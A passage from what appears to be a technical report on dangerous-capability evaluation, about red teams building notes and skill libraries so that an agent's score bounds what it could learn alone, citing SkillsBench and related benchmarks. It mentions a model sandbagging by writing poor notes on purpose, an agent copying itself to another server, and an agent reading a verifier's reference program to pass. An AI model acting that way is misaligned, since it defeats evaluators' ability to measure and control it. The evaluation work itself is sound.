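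Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask instead which behaviours a model can already produce. A language model could in principle produce almost any text, so they use "accessible support", the behaviours a model can produce in practice within a limited budget of attempts, search and training. They call training elicitation if it makes those behaviours more frequent, and creation if it adds new behaviours to that set.

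Some simple mathematics shows why elicitation can look like creation. When RL keeps a model close to its original version, the ideal result changes the odds between two answers as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(ΔR/β)

Here ΔR is how much more reward the better answer earns, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose the model initially gives the worse answer a thousand times as often as the better one. If ΔR/β is 7, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 1,100, which makes it slightly more common than the worse one. Benchmark scores would rise sharply, even though the model could already produce the better answer about once in a thousand attempts. If the better answer had started with zero probability, training would have left it there.

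Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

- The model already behaves in the desired way most of the time, and training makes it more consistent.
- The behaviour is rare, but it shows up if someone samples enough attempts.
- The behaviour depends on a chain of unlikely steps, so reaching it takes search, tools, feedback along the way or something similar.
- The behaviour is out of reach until the model gets new information or a different kind of training.

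Their main evidence for elicitation is that the original model can already do the task if it gets many more attempts. The imaginary agent from earlier would pass that check because it completed its ten-step task once in a hundred fresh starts. Its notes on the date format and the empty file then let it succeed often.

For agents with memory, however, the line between elicitation and creation is hard to apply. An agent that reads a server's error message has gained new information, which on Li and Liu's account can create a capability, yet a curated state is supposed to cover this kind of learning. A similar problem arises for Greenblatt and colleagues, who say a model possesses an ability if a "reasonable" prompt brings it out. They exclude a prompt containing a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary supplies the ability to translate words. But an agent that translated for six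 months and received corrections could compile much of a dictionary by itself. Evaluators therefore have to ask whether the agent could have obtained the material within its accumulation budget, B, even if supplying that material counts as "teaching".

### Carrying the method over to notes

Most parts of a fine-tuning test have a counterpart in a curated-state test.

| Fine-tuning | Curated state |
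|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Written skills and lessons |
| Training set and test set | Tasks the red team may study and tasks it may not see |
| Training teaches an ability the model lacked | Overshoot: the notes score higher than any state the agent could reach alone within B |
| Training fails to bring out an ability | Undershoot: the notes score lower than some state the agent could reach alone within B |

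If the demonstration results carry over to text, a few good notes may be enough to get an agent to use an ability it already has, but even many mediocre notes may never do so. The results for weak demonstrations are especially worrying because they correspond to a red team that knows less about the task than the agent does, which becomes more likely as agents improve.

A free run is more like RL, since the agent learns from its own attempts. If it almost never succeeds and the environment gives it little other feedback, it has little to learn from. Experts on the red team can still write down a solution, so their test is less likely to underestimate what the agent could learn by itself and more likely to overestimate it.

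Held-out tasks matter at least as much for notes as for training. A red team that has seen the test tasks can write the answers into a skill, deliberately or not, and the score then mostly measures whether the agent can look them up. Web-blocking like OpenAI's is also useful here, because an agent with open internet access could find the same answers.

The password-locked experiments also suggest a way to test the red team's method. Evaluators could plant a lesson of known value and check whether the agent uses it, much as Greenblatt and colleagues checked for an ability they had hidden themselves. To check for overshoot, evaluators can ask whether the agent could have learned each item in the notes from something it would encounter within B.

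### Where notes differ from weights

In fine-tuning, an optimiser keeps pushing the model towards a higher training score, and evaluators can plot that score to see whether it has stopped improving. People writing skills by hand have no optimiser. They write some skills, run a few tests, and stop when they run out of time or ideas. If their final score is 12%, an outsider can't tell whether another week of writing would have made it 13% or 40%. The team can at least record the score after every revision, so that readers can see whether it was still rising.

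It can also use an optimiser to improve the text. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple prompt and tries it on a small batch of tasks. A language model reads the attempts and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, works out what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set. For the next round, GEPA picks a prompt that is the best so far on at least one task, even if its average score is mediocre, which keeps the search from getting stuck on variants of a single idea. It stops after a fixed number of attempts and returns the prompt with the best average.

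GEPA optimises a system's prompts without changing its weights. A red team could in principle use a similar loop to improve skills and lessons, starting from human drafts. The search wouldn't be guaranteed to find the best text, but it would try many more revisions than a person could.

Another difference is that training on thousands of examples uses none of the model's context when it later does a task, while notes take up context every time the agent reads them. Skill folders save context, but only if the agent opens the right ones. So a red team can't add everything it knows and expect the score to rise.

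One clear advantage of notes over fine-tuned weights is that people can read them. An evaluator can remove one lesson and rerun the test to measure how much that lesson contributed to the score, but nobody can remove a single fact from a fine-tuned model's weights in this way. Overshoot should therefore be easier to diagnose in notes. If a high score depends on one sentence containing a secret the agent could never have discovered, evaluators can delete that sentence.

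Writing notes also requires no access to the weights, so an outside auditor can test a curated state on a model available only through a company's servers, provided the company lets the auditor install files in the harness. But this kind of test may miss some behavior, since changing the weights of the circuit-broken models brought out behavior that changing the text did not.

### Changing the text or changing the weights

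*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of improving an agent within the same budget of 8 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36. The agent got no outside knowledge or help from a stronger model. It could make more attempts at a task, take more steps in each attempt, rewrite its prompt after a failure, train on its own successes, or redesign the workflow that tells it how to plan and use tools.

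The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges written for high-school students. The base agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of up to 20 steps, and the best improvement raised performance by more than 40% over that baseline. Part of the gain came from retrying, because the improved agent could succeed on any of several attempts. But rewriting the prompt beat plain retrying with the same number of attempts, and it had the greatest potential of the five methods. To rewrite the prompt, the model read what had happened after each failure and wrote new guidance for its next try.

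The agent solved 33 of its practice tasks, and Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on those solutions. Five passes through this data also improved the agent's results on the unseen test tasks. After ten passes, its attempts had become more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

Changing the text also took less compute. It needed one extra call to the model per attempt, whereas training needed a set of practice tasks and repeated rounds of training and testing before the agent could start. This favours changing the text when compute is limited. However, the agent could rewrite its prompt this way only where it could restart the same task from the same point. If a failed attempt permanently changes the environment, the agent has to prepare on other tasks first.

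Each rewritten prompt was also specific to one task, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would gain from notes it carried between tasks. The test set had only 36 tasks, so each one counts for almost three percentage points. Even so, an evaluator who tests an agent with one fixed prompt, however many attempts the agent gets, could badly underestimate what it can do with advice it wrote for itself at a cost of a few dollars.

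Agrawal and colleagues compared text and weights more directly. Over six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a widely used RL method, by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. This is probably because GRPO reduces each attempt to a single number, while GEPA can use the whole written record. The comparison used one small model, Qwen3 8B, and gave GRPO 24,000 attempts, so it doesn't show what a much larger training run on a stronger model would achieve.

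*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines prompt optimisation with RL. Its method, FST, repeatedly runs the prompt optimiser GEPA during RL, so that the prompt and the weights change together. On HoVer-hard, a benchmark for checking claims against retrieved documents, FST clearly beat RL alone. Optimising the prompt once before RL did no better than RL alone, even when that single stage had as large a budget as FST used for prompt optimisation over its entire run.

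The FST model reached 21.2% with its own prompt but only 17.9% with a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the original model. A curated state that suits one version of a model may therefore suit the next less well, so evaluators should revise and retest it whenever the developer changes the weights.

On this evidence, neither fine-tuning nor editing an agent's text is always better. Editing text has worked better when attempts were scarce and written feedback was informative, while fine-tuning has recovered at least one hidden ability that prompting couldn't. Changing both together can work better than changing one after the other. A score from either fine-tuning or curated notes is therefore not necessarily an upper limit on what the other could achieve. If an agent's weights will stay fixed while its notes grow, evaluators need to test the notes. If an adversary could change both the weights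 and the notes, the worst-case test should change both too, preferably in the same run.

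## Human-written skills against skills agents make themselves

If people reliably write better skills than an agent does, a red team's skill library is a plausible upper limit on what the agent could build alone. Most of the direct evidence comparing the two comes from one benchmark, SkillsBench. Human-written skills did much better than agent-written ones when agents had to write theirs before trying the task, but agents that could practise and revise often produced better skills than people did.

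### SkillsBench

Li and colleagues collected 400 candidate tasks from 142 contributors and kept 87. The tasks cover eight fields, including finance, natural science and cybersecurity, and all but six would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each task runs in a fresh container, an isolated copy of a small computer system. A verifier, written in ordinary code, then runs a fixed list of tests on the finished output, so the score doesn't depend on a model grading the output.

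The agent attempts the tasks under three conditions. With no skills, it gets only the instruction. With curated skills, it also gets a folder of skills that people wrote for that class of problem, and it decides whether to open them. With self-generated skills, one session of the agent writes the skills, and a second session tries the task with them.

In the mid-2026 version, Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Some of the largest gains came from a single convention that the agents didn't apply on their own. In one task, the agent had to find flood-prone stations in river-flow data, and without skills it passed 1.9% of the time. With a human-written skill that named the statistical distribution US government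 hydrologists use for floods and gave the function calls for it, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

Li and colleagues tested self-generated skills on three of the combinations. The agents did worse with their own skills than with none, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These losses are much larger than in the February 2026 version of the paper, where self-generated skills lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points and curated skills raised them by an average of 16.2.

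Human-written skills scored 26 to 36 points above the agents' own, but the selection of tasks and skills favoured them, so the gap alone doesn't show that they are a safe ceiling. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on their 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. The gain from curated skills would probably be smaller on tasks that weren't selected this way.

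Even among these 87 tasks, curated skills lowered the pass rate on 13. Some skills prescribed a heavy method where a quick one would have worked. Others replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by itself, or directed the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. An evaluator should therefore keep the fresh-start score and use it wherever it is higher than the curated score.

The harness also affects how much an agent gains from the same skills. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in two harnesses, 43.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands. With curated skills, it scored 61.2% in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. A curated score from one harness is therefore not an upper bound for another.

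### Why the agents' own skills did worse

Li and colleagues read a small sample of failed and successful runs to find out what had gone wrong. The most common problem was that the second session never opened the skills, which happened in 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI.

In the Claude Code runs, having the agent write skills also interfered with the tasks themselves. One task was to convert a 3D scene to a different file format. During the skill-writing session, the agent produced a correct file and checked it, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task. The run ended before the agent had finished writing the skill or submitted an answer.

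When agents did use their own skills, they sometimes trusted a wrong guess. In a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote in its skill, as a "critical gotcha", that the coordinates were in millimetres. In the later solving session, it followed the note without checking it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill for this task included a warning against that assumption. The case isn't entirely clear-cut, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the verifier to also accept the millimetre reading.

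The main limitation of this condition is that the agent wrote its skills before trying to solve the task. It could look around the environment, but it had no failed attempt or verifier result to learn from, so the experiment mostly measures what a model can write down from general knowledge.

### Letting agents try, fail and revise

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolver*, gave the agent a chance to practise. For each SkillsBench task, they used a practice version with the same structure but different data and file names. The agent then works through a loop:

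1. It writes four different plans for the practice task, for example with different algorithms, and a fresh agent tries each plan.
2. It compares the attempts that passed with those that failed, and writes a skill containing what the failed attempts lacked.
3. An auditor, which is a separate session that can't see the writer's reasoning, checks whether the skill fits only the practice task or is likely to go unused. If the audit finds a fault, the agent corrects it.
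4. Four more agents try the practice task with the skill installed, and the agent revises the skill where it misled them or left something out.

The agent then picks its best version, and fresh agents try the real task five times with it. On 83 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code passed 29.9% of the time without skills, 43.6% with the human-written skills and 56.9% with its own. It passed 48.2% of the time with its own skills after one round, so the second round accounts for about two-thirds of their lead over the human-written skills. The process cost $3.92 per task.

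Revision alone wasn't enough. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested skill-creator, Anthropic's guide to writing skills, after adapting it to run without a person. This version had the same practice tasks and also revised its skills twice, but other model sessions graded its trial runs. It reached only 33.9% and cost more, at $6.97 per task. The two methods differ in several ways, so the source of the feedback may not explain the whole gap.

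*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of feedback. Its agent works on the benchmark task itself but can't see the verifier's tests. A second model session reads the task and the agent's output, writes its own tests, and explains what failed. When the output passes all of these tests, the real verifier runs and reports only whether the output passed. If it didn't, the second session has to write harder tests. The agent gets at most five of the real verifier's verdicts and used 2.4 per task on average.

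With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, this method reached 71.1% on 85 tasks, compared with 53.5% for human-written skills and 30.6% for no skills. The first draft of the skills did no better than having none, but the pass rate rose to 44% by the second round, 63% by the third and 75% by the fifth. An evaluator who stopped after two rounds would have wrongly concluded that the method could not beat human-written skills.

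CoEvoSkills has no separate practice version of each task. The verdicts that guide the loop come from the same tests that later decide the score, so the result measures how well an agent can learn a task it will meet again. This is realistic for an agent with a memory, but easier than learning from one task and succeeding at another.

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) also lets the agent improve its method for improving skills. The agent follows a meta-skill, which is a skill for improving other skills. It reads the record of a failed attempt, proposes one or two revisions, tests them, sends them to an independent reviewer and decides what to try next. It first applies this procedure to the meta-skill, then uses the improved meta-skill on all the tasks.

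The tasks, practice versions and number of final attempts were the same as for SkillEvolver. GPT-6 Luna in the Codex harness passed 45.5% of attempts without skills, 56.4% with human-written skills and 60.7% with its own. With the original meta-skill, it passed 55.9%, just below the rate with human-written skills. The 4.3-point lead of its own skills over human-written ones is about 18 more passes in 415 attempts, which could be luck in a single comparison. But Tao and colleagues found similar leads of 5.3 points with another model and 3.6 points with another harness.

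### Why the scores can't be compared across papers

The table shows the main results, with pass rates as percentages.

| Source of the agent-made skills | Model and harness | Tasks | Feedback while writing | No skills | Human-written | Agent-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written before trying, Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 87 | None | 43.0 | 61.2 | 34.9 |
| Written before trying, Li and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Codex | 87 | None | 46.8 | 66.5 | 35.5 |
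| Written before trying, Li and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 87 | None | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.5 |
| SkillEvolver, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 83 | Verifier results on a practice version | 29.9 | 43.6 | 56.9 |
| CoEvoSkills, Zhang, Fan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 85 | Substitute tests, then pass or fail from the real verifier | 30.6 | 53.5 | 71.1 |
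| Skill∞, Tao and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna, Codex | 83 | Verifier results on a practice version | 45.5 | 56.4 | 60.7 |
| SkillEvolver, rerun by Tao and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna, Codex | 83 | Verifier results on a practice version | 45.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Only comparisons within a row are safe, so the last column should not be used to rank the methods. The SkillEvolver and CoEvoSkills experiments used the same model and harness and got nearly the same score without skills, yet the human-written skills scored 43.6% in one and 53.5% in the other. The task sets differ slightly, and the instructions in the CoEvoSkills experiment tell the agent that skills are available, which may have made it use them more. CoEvoSkills also counts an attempt as a pass only if every test passes, whereas Tao and colleagues count any attempt with a positive reward.

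The last two rows show that whether a method beats a given set of human-written skills can depend on the model. SkillEvolver beat the human-written skills by 13.3 points with Claude Opus 4.6, but scored 1.9 points below them when Tao and colleagues ran it with GPT-6 Luna. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result with one model will hold for another.

Simpler methods consistently scored well below human-written skills. In the three papers that tested it, Skill-creator raised the score by 2.5 to 4.0 points compared with using no skills. Skills that agents wrote before trying the task raised the score by 1.4 points in the CoEvoSkills experiment and lowered it by 2.6 points in the experiment by Tao and colleagues. The losses of 8 to 11 points that Li and colleagues report may therefore be partly due to how they set up that condition. But none of these three groups found a large benefit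 from skills written without practice.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues explain their result by "human–machine cognitive misalignment", meaning that procedures people find natural don't suit the way a model works. One of their main pieces of evidence is that human-written skills lowered scores in natural science. Two other studies found the opposite. Across the 18 combinations that Li and colleagues tested, natural science gained 28.8 points from human-written skills, more than any other field. Tao and colleagues found a gain of 17.1 points.

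A simpler explanation may be repeated revision. Contributors to SkillsBench had to test each task with an agent, both with and without the skills, and reviewers could ask for changes. But the skills had to be general guidance for a class of problems, and the submission rules didn't require anyone to keep revising them until a particular model succeeded. A determined red team can keep revising its skills until the agent succeeds, so it should do better than the human-written scores in the table.

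### Neither library is a ceiling for the other

Average scores don't show how much two skill libraries differ on individual tasks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared SkillEvolver's skills with human-written ones on 83 tasks. The agent's skills scored higher on 24, the human-written skills scored higher on 21, and the two tied on 38. A red team that installed the human-written library and treated its score as an upper bound would therefore have set the bound too low on 29% of the tasks, and using the agent's library instead would have set it too low on 25%.

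The human-written skills tended to win where a task depended on a specialised convention that the agent hadn't picked up in practice. The agent could also learn the wrong lesson. In one task, filling in a small-claims court form, it succeeded in all four recorded attempts without any skill. It had practised on a medical intake form, where a box should be left empty if the case description doesn't mention the topic. But the court form has boxes that the applicant must mark "no", and the agent failed all five attempts with the lesson from the medical form installed.

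Tao and colleagues found the same pattern in different groups of tasks. On 19 tasks, the agent never succeeded either alone or with human-written skills, but it passed 30.5% of the time with Skill∞'s. On another group, the agent never succeeded alone, but it passed at least 40% of the time with human-written skills and only 29.2% with Skill∞'s. Tao and colleagues grouped the tasks by these same scores, so chance exaggerates the contrast a little. For example, an agent that solves a task one time in ten with human-written skills would still fail all five attempts 59% of the time.

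A better candidate for the ceiling is the highest score on each task. If Pₜ is the success rate on task t, and the agent can start with nothing (∅), the human-written library (h) or the agent-made library (a), the estimate over n tasks is

(1/n) Σₜ max[Pₜ(∅), Pₜ(h), Pₜ(a)]

Judging from the published totals, choosing the better of the two libraries for each task would raise SkillEvolver's average from 56.9% to between about 62% and 73%. The increase would recover what SkillEvolver lost on the 21 tasks where the human-written skills did better. Its average lead of 13.3 points over 83 tasks is worth about 11 tasks. It can have gained at most 24 tasks' worth from the 24 it won, so it lost at most 13 on those 21. If it lost each by at least one attempt in five, it lost at least 4.2 in total. Allowing the option of no skills could raise the average further, as the court form shows.

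Some of that increase would be noise. Suppose two libraries are equally good and each succeeds half the time on a task. With five attempts each, their scores will differ about three times in four, and the higher score will average 62% rather than 50%. The evaluators can avoid this by using one set of attempts to choose the library for each task and a fresh set to measure it.

The per-task maximum is deliberately generous to the agent. It assumes that the agent always uses the better library, although an agent with both libraries might open the wrong skill. A safety claim should err in this direction. The evaluators can also take the maximum within each kind of harm before averaging, which fits the requirement that the bound hold for each kind separately.

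However, the maximum covers only what the people or one short run of the loop discovered. Tao and colleagues tested Skill∞ with different search budgets on a subset of tasks. The pass rate was 12.5% without skills, 47.5% when the agent could try one revision and 82.5% when it could try eight, and it rose with each doubling from one to eight. They chose tasks where the usual budget had already helped a lot, so the size of the gain won't generalise. But the pass rate showed no sign of levelling off, so a red team that runs such a loop briefly may still underestimate what an agent could learn by running it for months.

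### How much carries over to dangerous tasks

The agents whose skills outperformed human-written ones had a lot of help. SkillEvolver's agent learned from the verifier which practice attempts had passed. If it still couldn't tell what was wrong, it could read the practice task's tests, and then the reference solution. Skill∞'s agent could read them too, and its success on a task about exporting parts of a 3D scene depended on that kind of material. Its individual parts were correct, but the combined files failed. The agent then found the right grouping rule in the program that had generated the correct answers, and wrote a script that applied it. It went from failing every attempt to passing all five.

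An agent in use would rarely have the program that generated the answers. It might still have a kind of verifier, because it can tell whether it has succeeded at some dangerous tasks. For example, an agent that tries to copy itself to another server can check whether the copy responds. Practice is harder to get, because a failed attempt on a real system may lock the agent out or alert someone. The agent therefore can't just send four copies to try four plans. But its ordinary work may teach it many of the same steps without any risk.

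The setup in CoEvoSkills is closer to what a deployed agent would have, since it needs only a few pass-or-fail verdicts and a second session to write tests. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also point to OpenSkill, a 2026 system that draws its skills and checks from openly available material, without supervision on the target task. If agents can build good verifiers themselves, they can learn this way in many more places. An evaluator who leaves such methods out of the accumulation budget, B, needs evidence that the agent couldn't use them.

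Cybersecurity is the dangerous field that SkillsBench covers most directly, and there the results conflict.

| Experiment | Tasks | No skills | Human-written | Agent-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillEvolver with Claude Opus 4.6, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | 8 | 27.5% | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| Skill∞ with GPT-6 Luna in Codex, Tao and colleagues | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Skill∞ with GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, Tao and colleagues | 7 | not given | 74.3% | 62.9% |
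| Skill∞ with GPT-6 Luna in OpenCode, Tao and colleagues | 7 | not given | 65.7% | 68.6% |

In the CoEvoSkills experiment, the agent's skills beat the human-written ones in this field by 23.2 points. In the second row of the table, the agent's own skills didn't help, while the human-written ones added 17 points. With seven tasks and five attempts at each, that difference amounts to only six runs. SkillEvolver's figures need extra caution because its breakdown by field covers only tasks with recorded runs, and weighting its field scores by number of tasks gives an average of about 64% rather than the reported 56.9%.

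The security tasks that Li and colleagues describe include detecting intrusions and repairing a known vulnerability, so they provide more evidence about defence than attack. Wei and colleagues' experiment on capture-the-flag challenges is the closest evidence so far on attack, but it didn't test notes that an agent carries from one challenge to the next.

Written procedures can also be expected to help less in some kinds of attack. A note is useful when it gives the agent information it wouldn't find in time by itself. If an error message shows the mistake, the agent can often correct it within the same attempt, and a note saves only a step. Notes help far more with silent failures, like the empty export file in the ten-step example.

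Most failures on SkillsBench seem to occur without an error message. Of the failures without skills, Li and colleagues class 90% as verification failures, 2% as timeouts and almost none as execution errors. This suggests that the agents usually finished the task and submitted an answer that looked right to them but failed the tests. Agents that chose the wrong distribution for floods, for example, would have seen no error. On tasks where the tools report every mistake promptly, skills might add far less, because the agent can work out much of their content as it goes.

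If so, a red team could write excellent notes and the agent would still do hardly better than it does without them. That small gain wouldn't necessarily mean that the notes were bad or that the agent had little left to learn. Quick feedback also gives the agent better material for its own notes, and notes that save a few steps can matter when time is short. In the SkillEvolver experiment, agents with evolved skills used 19% fewer tokens and took 24% less time than agents without skills, although the two groups worked on different versions of the tasks. Savings of that size could let an agent complete an attack if it usually runs out of time two steps before the end.

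Internet access or a shared store would widen the budget again, because an agent wouldn't have to invent any of these methods. SkillEvolver is itself a skill, so any agent that can load skills can load it. One model can also use a library that another developed. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed, its pass rate rose from 10.4% to 54.5%, slightly above what the stronger model achieved with human-written skills. If the agent under test can obtain such a library, the red team has to match what the strongest available agent could write, even if the agent under test could never have written it alone.

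## Building the curated state

If a red team wants its score to serve as a ceiling, it has to write better notes than the agent would probably write for itself, even with practice and revision. The work has six steps. Experiments on skills and memory support most of the steps individually, but not the sequence as a whole.

This example illustrates each step with a harmless task and invented numbers. A chain of shops has one file of till records per branch, and the files contain errors. The agent must merge the files into one clean table, and a verifier compares the result with a correct copy. The team has 20 practice tasks of this kind and another 20 that it won't look at until the end. From a fresh start, the agent makes five attempts at each practice task and succeeds in 10 of the 100.

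### Step 1: find where the fresh agent fails

A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close the agent came. Li and colleagues describe a SkillsBench task in which an agent had to find how far an earthquake was from the edge of a tectonic plate. The agent used the right formula and passed seven of the eight tests, but it used the wrong coordinates for the plate boundary, so its answer was off by about 300 km. In an economics task, an agent built a sound workbook but left out the employment data, an optimisation and the depreciation rate. Both attempts count as failures, although the first agent needed one fact and the second needed several procedures.

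The team should therefore break the task into steps and measure the agent's success at each. Because an early failure can hide a later one, the agent should start each step with correct work up to that point. In the ten-step example from earlier, nine fresh runs in ten went wrong at step 4, so the team would have seen little of the problem at step 7. When the team tests each step this way with the till records, the agent nearly always reads and saves the files properly, but it gets the dates right only 40% of the time and removes the right duplicates only 25% of the time. Since 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, those two steps account for almost all the failures.

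Some failures aren't caused by missing knowledge. If the harness cuts off long outputs before the agent can read them, for example, a better note about dates won't help. UK AISI's checklist for its researchers includes finding and fixing egregious failures and making sure the agent uses its tools properly.

### Step 2: choose the authors

The team needs someone who knows the subject, someone who knows this model, and the model itself.

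Subject experts know conventions that an agent may never work out. Without skills, none of the 18 combinations of model and harness that Li and colleagues tested could analyse a hedge fund's filings with the US financial regulator. The pass rate was 68.5% with a skill that explained where to find the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare two quarters.

An expert may still write a note that the model ignores or misreads. UK AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and warns that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Someone on the team should therefore have spent many hours reading this model's attempts, so that they know, for example, whether it gives up early or overlooks hints as gpt-oss-120b did.

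The model should write its own library in addition to the human ones, using a refinement loop like SkillEvolver's, because agents that could practise found methods that people had missed. If the model might be sandbagging, its library should compete with the human ones and never replace them, because the model could write poor notes on purpose.

The incentives of those who write the curated state also matter. A developer that wants to release the agent benefits from a low score, so it helps if the writers come from outside the product team and get credit for raising the score. For the till records, the writers are an accountant, an engineer who works with the model every day, and the agent.

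### Step 3: write skills for classes of tasks and lessons for recurring errors

A skill should cover a whole class of tasks, such as merging till records, while a lesson should correct one error that keeps coming back. Li and colleagues compared attempts with and without skills on the ten tasks where skills helped most, by 67 points on average. The successful skills had some of these features:

- a script with sensible default settings, where a weaker skill would only describe the method
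- the name of the standard data source, and any oddity in how it stores the data
- the exact format that the output must have
- a condition that every correct answer satisfies
- a description specific enough for the agent to pick the skill on its first look through the list

The third and fourth features need care because a benchmark's verifier may check details that wouldn't matter in the real task. The red team should include a format or condition only if the real task requires it, and there should be a separate check for leaked answers.

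Li and colleagues also suggest how to avoid the harm that some skills caused. A skill should mark its optional steps, include a quicker route, and specify when it doesn't apply. If it has the agent use an unfamiliar tool, it should include instructions for checking the result and handling tool failures.

For the till records, the accountant's first draft ignores most of this advice:

> Name: sales-cleaning. Description: Helps with data.
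>
> Clean the files carefully and follow best practice. Load everything into a database and validate it against a full schema. Convert all dates to one format. Remove duplicate rows by receipt number. Check your work.

With this skill, the agent's score falls from 10% to 5%. The advice on dates adds nothing, and the rule about duplicates is wrong, because a refund has the same receipt number as the original sale. The agent now deletes refunds that it would sometimes have kept. A better version reads:

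> Name: merge-till-records. Description: Use when combining till records from several branches into one sales table.
>
> 1. Work out the order of day and month separately for each file. Look for a number above 12, which must be the day. If there is none, use the order in another file from the same branch.
> 2. Delete a row only if its receipt number, time and amount all match another row's. A refund repeats the receipt number with a negative amount, so keep it.
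> 3. Run check_totals.py, which compares each branch's total with the figure on the last line of its file. If the script fails, add up the amounts yourself. If the totals differ, look first at the rows you deleted.

This version scores 47%. It isn't much longer than the first draft, but it includes several facts the agent lacked and a way for it to detect a silent mistake.

### Why a bigger library is not a worse case

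Installing everything the team knows may hurt the agent's performance. Li and colleagues compared the gain from skills with the number of skills supplied with each task and with the total length of those skills' main files. The last column of the table shows the gain divided by the failure rate without skills, which adjusts for the different starting points.

| Skills supplied with the task | Tasks | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Gain in points | Net share of failures removed |
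|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 | 27% |
| Two or three | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 | 29% |
| Four or more | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 | 15% |
| Compact text | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 | 30% |
| Standard length | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 | 27% |
| Detailed | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 | 24% |
| Exhaustive | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 | 1% |

Tasks with four or more skills gained about half as much as the others, and tasks with exhaustive documentation gained almost nothing. However, these comparisons are between different tasks, and nobody tested the same task with both a small library and a large one. A task that comes with five skills may be harder to teach, even though agents without skills did about equally well in all three groups. The exhaustive group has only five tasks, so its result could easily be due to chance.

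The settings may also have made long documents less useful. Li and colleagues list a context limit of 8,000 tokens, beyond which the oldest turns drop out. An agent that read a long manual at the start could have lost most of it before needing it. Agents might make better use of long skills in a harness that keeps more text.

Even so, the results show that a bigger library isn't necessarily a worse case. In the notation used earlier, if m is a memory state and u is an extra skill, P(m + u) can be lower than P(m). With the till records, for example, one wrong rule about duplicates halved the score. The worst case is the best-scoring selection from everything the team has written, and that selection may be quite small.

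The team can test the library with one skill removed at a time, then drop every skill whose removal left the score unchanged or raised it. For ten skills this takes ten tests, whereas there are too many possible selections (1,024) to test them all. The team should then test the reduced library as a whole, in case two of the dropped skills were substitutes for each other.

### Seeding lessons from graded attempts

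The people building the curated state don't have to invent every lesson. They can let the agent attempt some practice tasks, tell it which attempts succeeded, and have it write down what it learned. Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, to see how much an agent would gain if an expert graded its first ten tasks in a new job.

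Asgari and colleagues used GPT-5.5 on AppWorld and on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The agent attempted ten tasks in each setting, and the benchmark's own labels replaced the expert's verdicts. ACE, the playbook system described earlier, turned the attempts and verdicts into lessons. After that, the agent received no grades, and ACE updated the playbook from its own analysis of each attempt. The researchers compared this warm start with an ACE playbook that began empty. They ran five repeats of 50 tasks, half from each benchmark, and excluded the graded tasks from the scores.

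The warm playbook scored 84.0% and the one that began empty scored 81.2%. The 95% confidence interval for this 2.8-point difference runs from −4.6 to +10.2, so the graded lessons may have had no effect or done some harm. On tau2-bench alone, the difference was 6.4 points (−5.0 to +17.8). On AppWorld, the warm playbook did slightly worse. Asgari and colleagues point out that running code on AppWorld already gives the agent a signal of success, which would leave an expert less to add.

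On tau2-bench, the agent scored 74.4% without a playbook, 71.2% with one that began empty, and 77.6% with the warm one. Perhaps the agent learned some wrong lessons when it had to grade itself, and the expert's verdicts prevented this, but these differences are also within the noise.

A red team can grade hundreds of attempts, explain each failure and correct the lesson itself, rather than only give ten verdicts of right or wrong. The small gain here is therefore weak evidence of how much a curated state could add, but it is a good reason to measure the effect of seeded lessons before relying on them.

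### Deciding which lessons to keep

A lesson can help with the task it came from and still do harm elsewhere. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, had an agent write a lesson after each completed task and then measured its effect on four groups of cases: the original task with small variations, similar tasks, tasks that look similar but call for different behaviour, and tasks the agent could already do. For a lesson u and a group C, the effect is the average change in score:

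Δ(u) = (1/|C|) Σₜ [Pₜ(m + u) − Pₜ(m)]

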